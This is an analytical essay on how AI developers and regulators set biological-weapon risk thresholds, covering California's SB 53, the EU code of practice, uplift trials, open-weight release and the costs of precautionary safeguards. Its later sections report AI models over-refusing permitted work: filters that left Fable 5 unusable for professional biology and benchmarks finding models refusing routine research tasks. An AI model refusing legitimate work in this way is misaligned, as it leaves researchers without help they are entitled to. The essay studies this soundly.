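California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also lists routes to that harm, including expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

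The term "expert-level" describes how good the help is, not how much the user gains from it. In the Amazon study, a test based on quality alone would have raised concern about all four domains, while a test based on uplift would have raised concern about only one.

The law does include a comparison, though, because it excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can argue that a textbook already contains the answer, but not that a rival's chatbot would also have given it. On this point, the law is closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines than to Meta's.

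The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to describing uplift. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its CBRN category covers the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lowering barriers fits a novice who could not otherwise make a weapon. Increasing impact also covers an expert who could already make one and uses AI to make it more harmful, which novice trials do not test.

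Neither text gives a number for "expert-level" or "significantly". Developers set their own thresholds under both, but those that follow the EU code have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Company and legal definitions of catastrophe can also differ greatly. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its separate framework for legal compliance has a definition that includes more than 50 deaths in one incident. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but fall far short of the one in the scaling policy.

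SB 53 also makes the wording of voluntary thresholds more important, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2 the same way in its compliance framework and its scaling policy, so when it changes a threshold in both, it also changes what California can enforce.

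## Acting on slow and uncertain evidence

An AI company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it, and a laboratory trial takes far longer. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, described this mismatch in an essay for METR in February 2026. The trial took a team of four more than a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. By the time the results came out, about half a year after the participants had finished, the models tested were an older generation.

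Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. Righetti puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and models often surpass the experts on such benchmarks within months. Righetti thinks people who can run a large trial well are scarcer than money. Righetti has an interest in seeing more of this work and uses the essay to recruit for Active Site. But even two such trials a year would cost about $4 million, which several companies could share.

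A more conclusive trial would cost more. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. That is four times as many as Active Site had.

### Two trials a year

Righetti proposes that developers keep running benchmarks before each release, and that researchers run a large trial about every six months, rather than one for every model, to measure how much models with given benchmark scores help people. If models with certain scores gave novices little help, a developer would have some reason to expect the same of a new model with similar scores. If they gave a lot of help, developers could treat scores at that level as a warning.

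The check would be rough for some years. Only one large laboratory trial exists so far. Two more a year would bring the total to five after two years, and by then the best models might score outside the range the trials had covered. If each result took half a year to appear, developers would always be relying on evidence about models that were six to twelve months old. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people and gives them each new model as it appears, could help if decision-makers needed constant evidence. It would need new control participants throughout, because people who sign up in December may differ from those who signed up in June.

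Righetti also points out that most of the costs are fixed, and that giving participants another model is straightforward. That works for a trial like Active Site's, where people could choose among several companies' models, but such a trial cannot show which model helped. Estimating each model's effect would require a separate group of participants for each one.

Trials of expert teams working on new problems would be harder still, partly because success is difficult to define when no established procedure exists. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

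Righetti states that the plan depends on developers being able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than its benchmark scores suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk before then may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The plan fails if nobody can undo the release, if the stakes between trials are too high, or if the next trial is too far away.

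A company can withdraw a closed model quickly. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 soon after their June launch because of restrictions under US export controls. HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, reported that the suspension followed concerns raised by Amazon's researchers about Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had restored access by early July. No uplift trial was involved, but Anthropic could have responded to one in the same way. Withdrawing a model prevents further help, but users keep the answers they have already received.

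### Models that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. People keep the copies they have downloaded, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this means for risk thresholds. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company whose own open-weight releases the advice would constrain.

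Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can assess it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight developer has to assess the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model after modifying it. Novices who lack the skill to modify the model could download a version that someone else had altered. But the largest open models need expensive computing equipment, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

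The timing problem is also worse for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues describe removing hazardous material from the training data as one of the most durable protections available, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a developer has to do this before training the model, and so before anyone can test it in a trial. If a trial later finds large uplift, the remaining responses lie outside the model, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

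One compromise is to release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then offered the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer could extend the middle stage until a laboratory trial had finished, so that it could still withdraw the model while the evidence was missing. If the trial took as long as Active Site's, the delay could be a year or more, and few companies would accept that unless their competitors did too.

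### Three rules for deciding

While the evidence is uncertain, a developer or regulator can follow one of three rules. Each leads to a different kind of mistake.

| Rule | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards unless tests rule out danger | Legitimate users lose useful help | Safeguards are in place before anyone has measured the uplift |
| Add safeguards only once a trial shows uplift | Users lose nothing | Anyone can use the unguarded model until a trial detects the effect |
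| Compare each release with models already available | Users usually lose nothing | The developer may release it anyway if equals exist |

Waiting for proof would have been a poor rule for AI developers in 2025. Even if a model really doubled the odds of success, a trial like Active Site's would have failed to produce a statistically significant result nearly two times in three.

The precautionary rule has the opposite weakness, because small trials can almost never rule out danger. Even if AI made no difference, researchers would need about 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling from 6.6%.

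Neither rule considers the size of the possible losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one-in-five chance that a new model raises the yearly probability of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so safeguards that prevent half of it are worth $100 million a year. They are worth using if they cost users less than that in lost work, even though the model is probably harmless. If the chance of danger is one in 50, the same safeguards are worth only $10 million a year. A developer can therefore be right to act on a danger that it considers unlikely, but it also needs to know what its safeguards cost.

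The calculation assumes that an attacker cannot switch to another model. If an equally capable model without safeguards is available, safeguards on the new one prevent much less harm, which is the argument for judging each release by its marginal risk.

### Small steps and equal rivals

Reflection used this reasoning for Beam, the open-weight model whose 20-person trial found no significant difference from a rival. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because its contribution is immaterial compared with that of existing open models. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared, but the top five were within one percentage point of each other. All 13 scored well above the 31% that Reflection used as its reference for human experts, so a fixed limit at that level would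 have flagged all of them. A developer that compared each model only with those already released could still have approved nearly all of them.

The reasoning can fail even when every developer applies it honestly. Suppose three companies finish equally capable open models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that the other two models will be available anyway, so its own release adds no risk. If all three release their models, risk increases, but the increase does not appear in any company's assessment. The same thing can happen over time, when each model is only slightly better than the last.

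The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts, therefore recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk with that level. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to regularly review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

A fixed limit gives a developer no guidance on what to do after others have passed it. Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning reasonably argue that withholding a model then achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one, and that it deprives researchers and businesses of the new model's benefits. Such models are common. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below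 its leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

The reply is strong only when the existing model is open, similarly capable and about as easy to use. A closed model with the same score is a poor comparison for an open one, because its developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. A model that a competitor has promised but not released is a worse comparison, because it may never appear. Models with equal scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class, so more people could afford to run it. Even when the existing model meets all three conditions, the reply justifies one more release at the current level of risk but does not show that this level is acceptable.

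### What precaution costs

Fable 5 is the best-documented example of the downsides of precaution. At launch, its filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. All safeguards combined, including those for cybersecurity, affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average is a poor measure of the effect on the people blocked most often. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and were blocked every time, they could not use the model for their work, but the overall figure would still be below 5%. In August, Anthropic updated the filters and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. The update mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker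 model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Scientists have waited longer for an alternative. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access to the unrestricted biology abilities within weeks. In August, it announced that it had enrolled its first participants. In September, only a set of US organisations could use the model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded the programme, but the public model still had strong biology safeguards.

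Nobody knows how much science this has delayed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its own drug-design work about ten times as fast, which suggests that the loss could be large. But a blocked scientist can still use an Opus model, and Anthropic does not say how much faster the work goes with Mythos 5 than with Opus. Anthropic also sells both models, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

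Precautions can also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, one company's precautions may reduce overall risk less than they appear to.

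Zvi Mowshowitz defended the broad filters by arguing that users' alternative in June was to have only the older model. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, since someone whose request is blocked gets what they would have had anyway. It becomes weaker over time, because the broad filters should then be compared with the more precise ones the company could have built.

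Research on refusals shows that developers have room to improve. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave identical biology research prompts to 19 leading models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing risky requests from safe ones but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at making that distinction and no better at detecting dual-use requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested models as agents, found that they refused routine tasks often enough to hinder legitimate research.

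*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and concluded that models can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. In Reflection's results on the same benchmark, for example, an open model called Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk requests and answered at least 97.7% of the harmless ones. However, the benchmark's harmless questions are easier to recognise as harmless than much of a working virologist's research. A better filter cannot remove the trade-off for requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes, so developers need to know who is asking.

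### Results that would justify a change

Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a trial result that would have clearer policy implications, now that researchers know how novices perform without AI. Righetti does not propose it as a legal limit. Such a gain would more than triple the 6.6% success rate of the Active Site control group. Forecasters' estimates for a repeat of the trial imply that a gain of this size would roughly double their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.

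A trial of the same size would probably detect an effect that large but could not measure it precisely. If it found a gain of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 26 points. Developers and regulators should therefore decide in advance whether the measured gain or the whole interval must be at least 15 points, because the second standard is much harder to meet.

The result would matter most where companies have not already taken precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply safeguards to their leading models, so a 15-point gain would mainly be a reason to strengthen those safeguards. It could give a developer who is about to publish a model's weights a reason to withhold them. A regulator could use it to justify requirements for companies that have added no safeguards voluntarily.

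Righetti argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them, because classifiers for CBRN risks probably take months to build. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to find and correct unnecessary refusals, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company therefore needs one trigger for starting work on safeguards and a later one for having them reliably in place.

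The earlier trigger is harder to measure in a laboratory. If it were a gain of 5 percentage points, researchers would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Benchmarks and written trials are faster and cheaper, so they are better suited to deciding when to start building safeguards. Laboratory trials are more useful for deciding whether to strengthen those safeguards, or to relax them if a large enough trial of current models finds little benefit.
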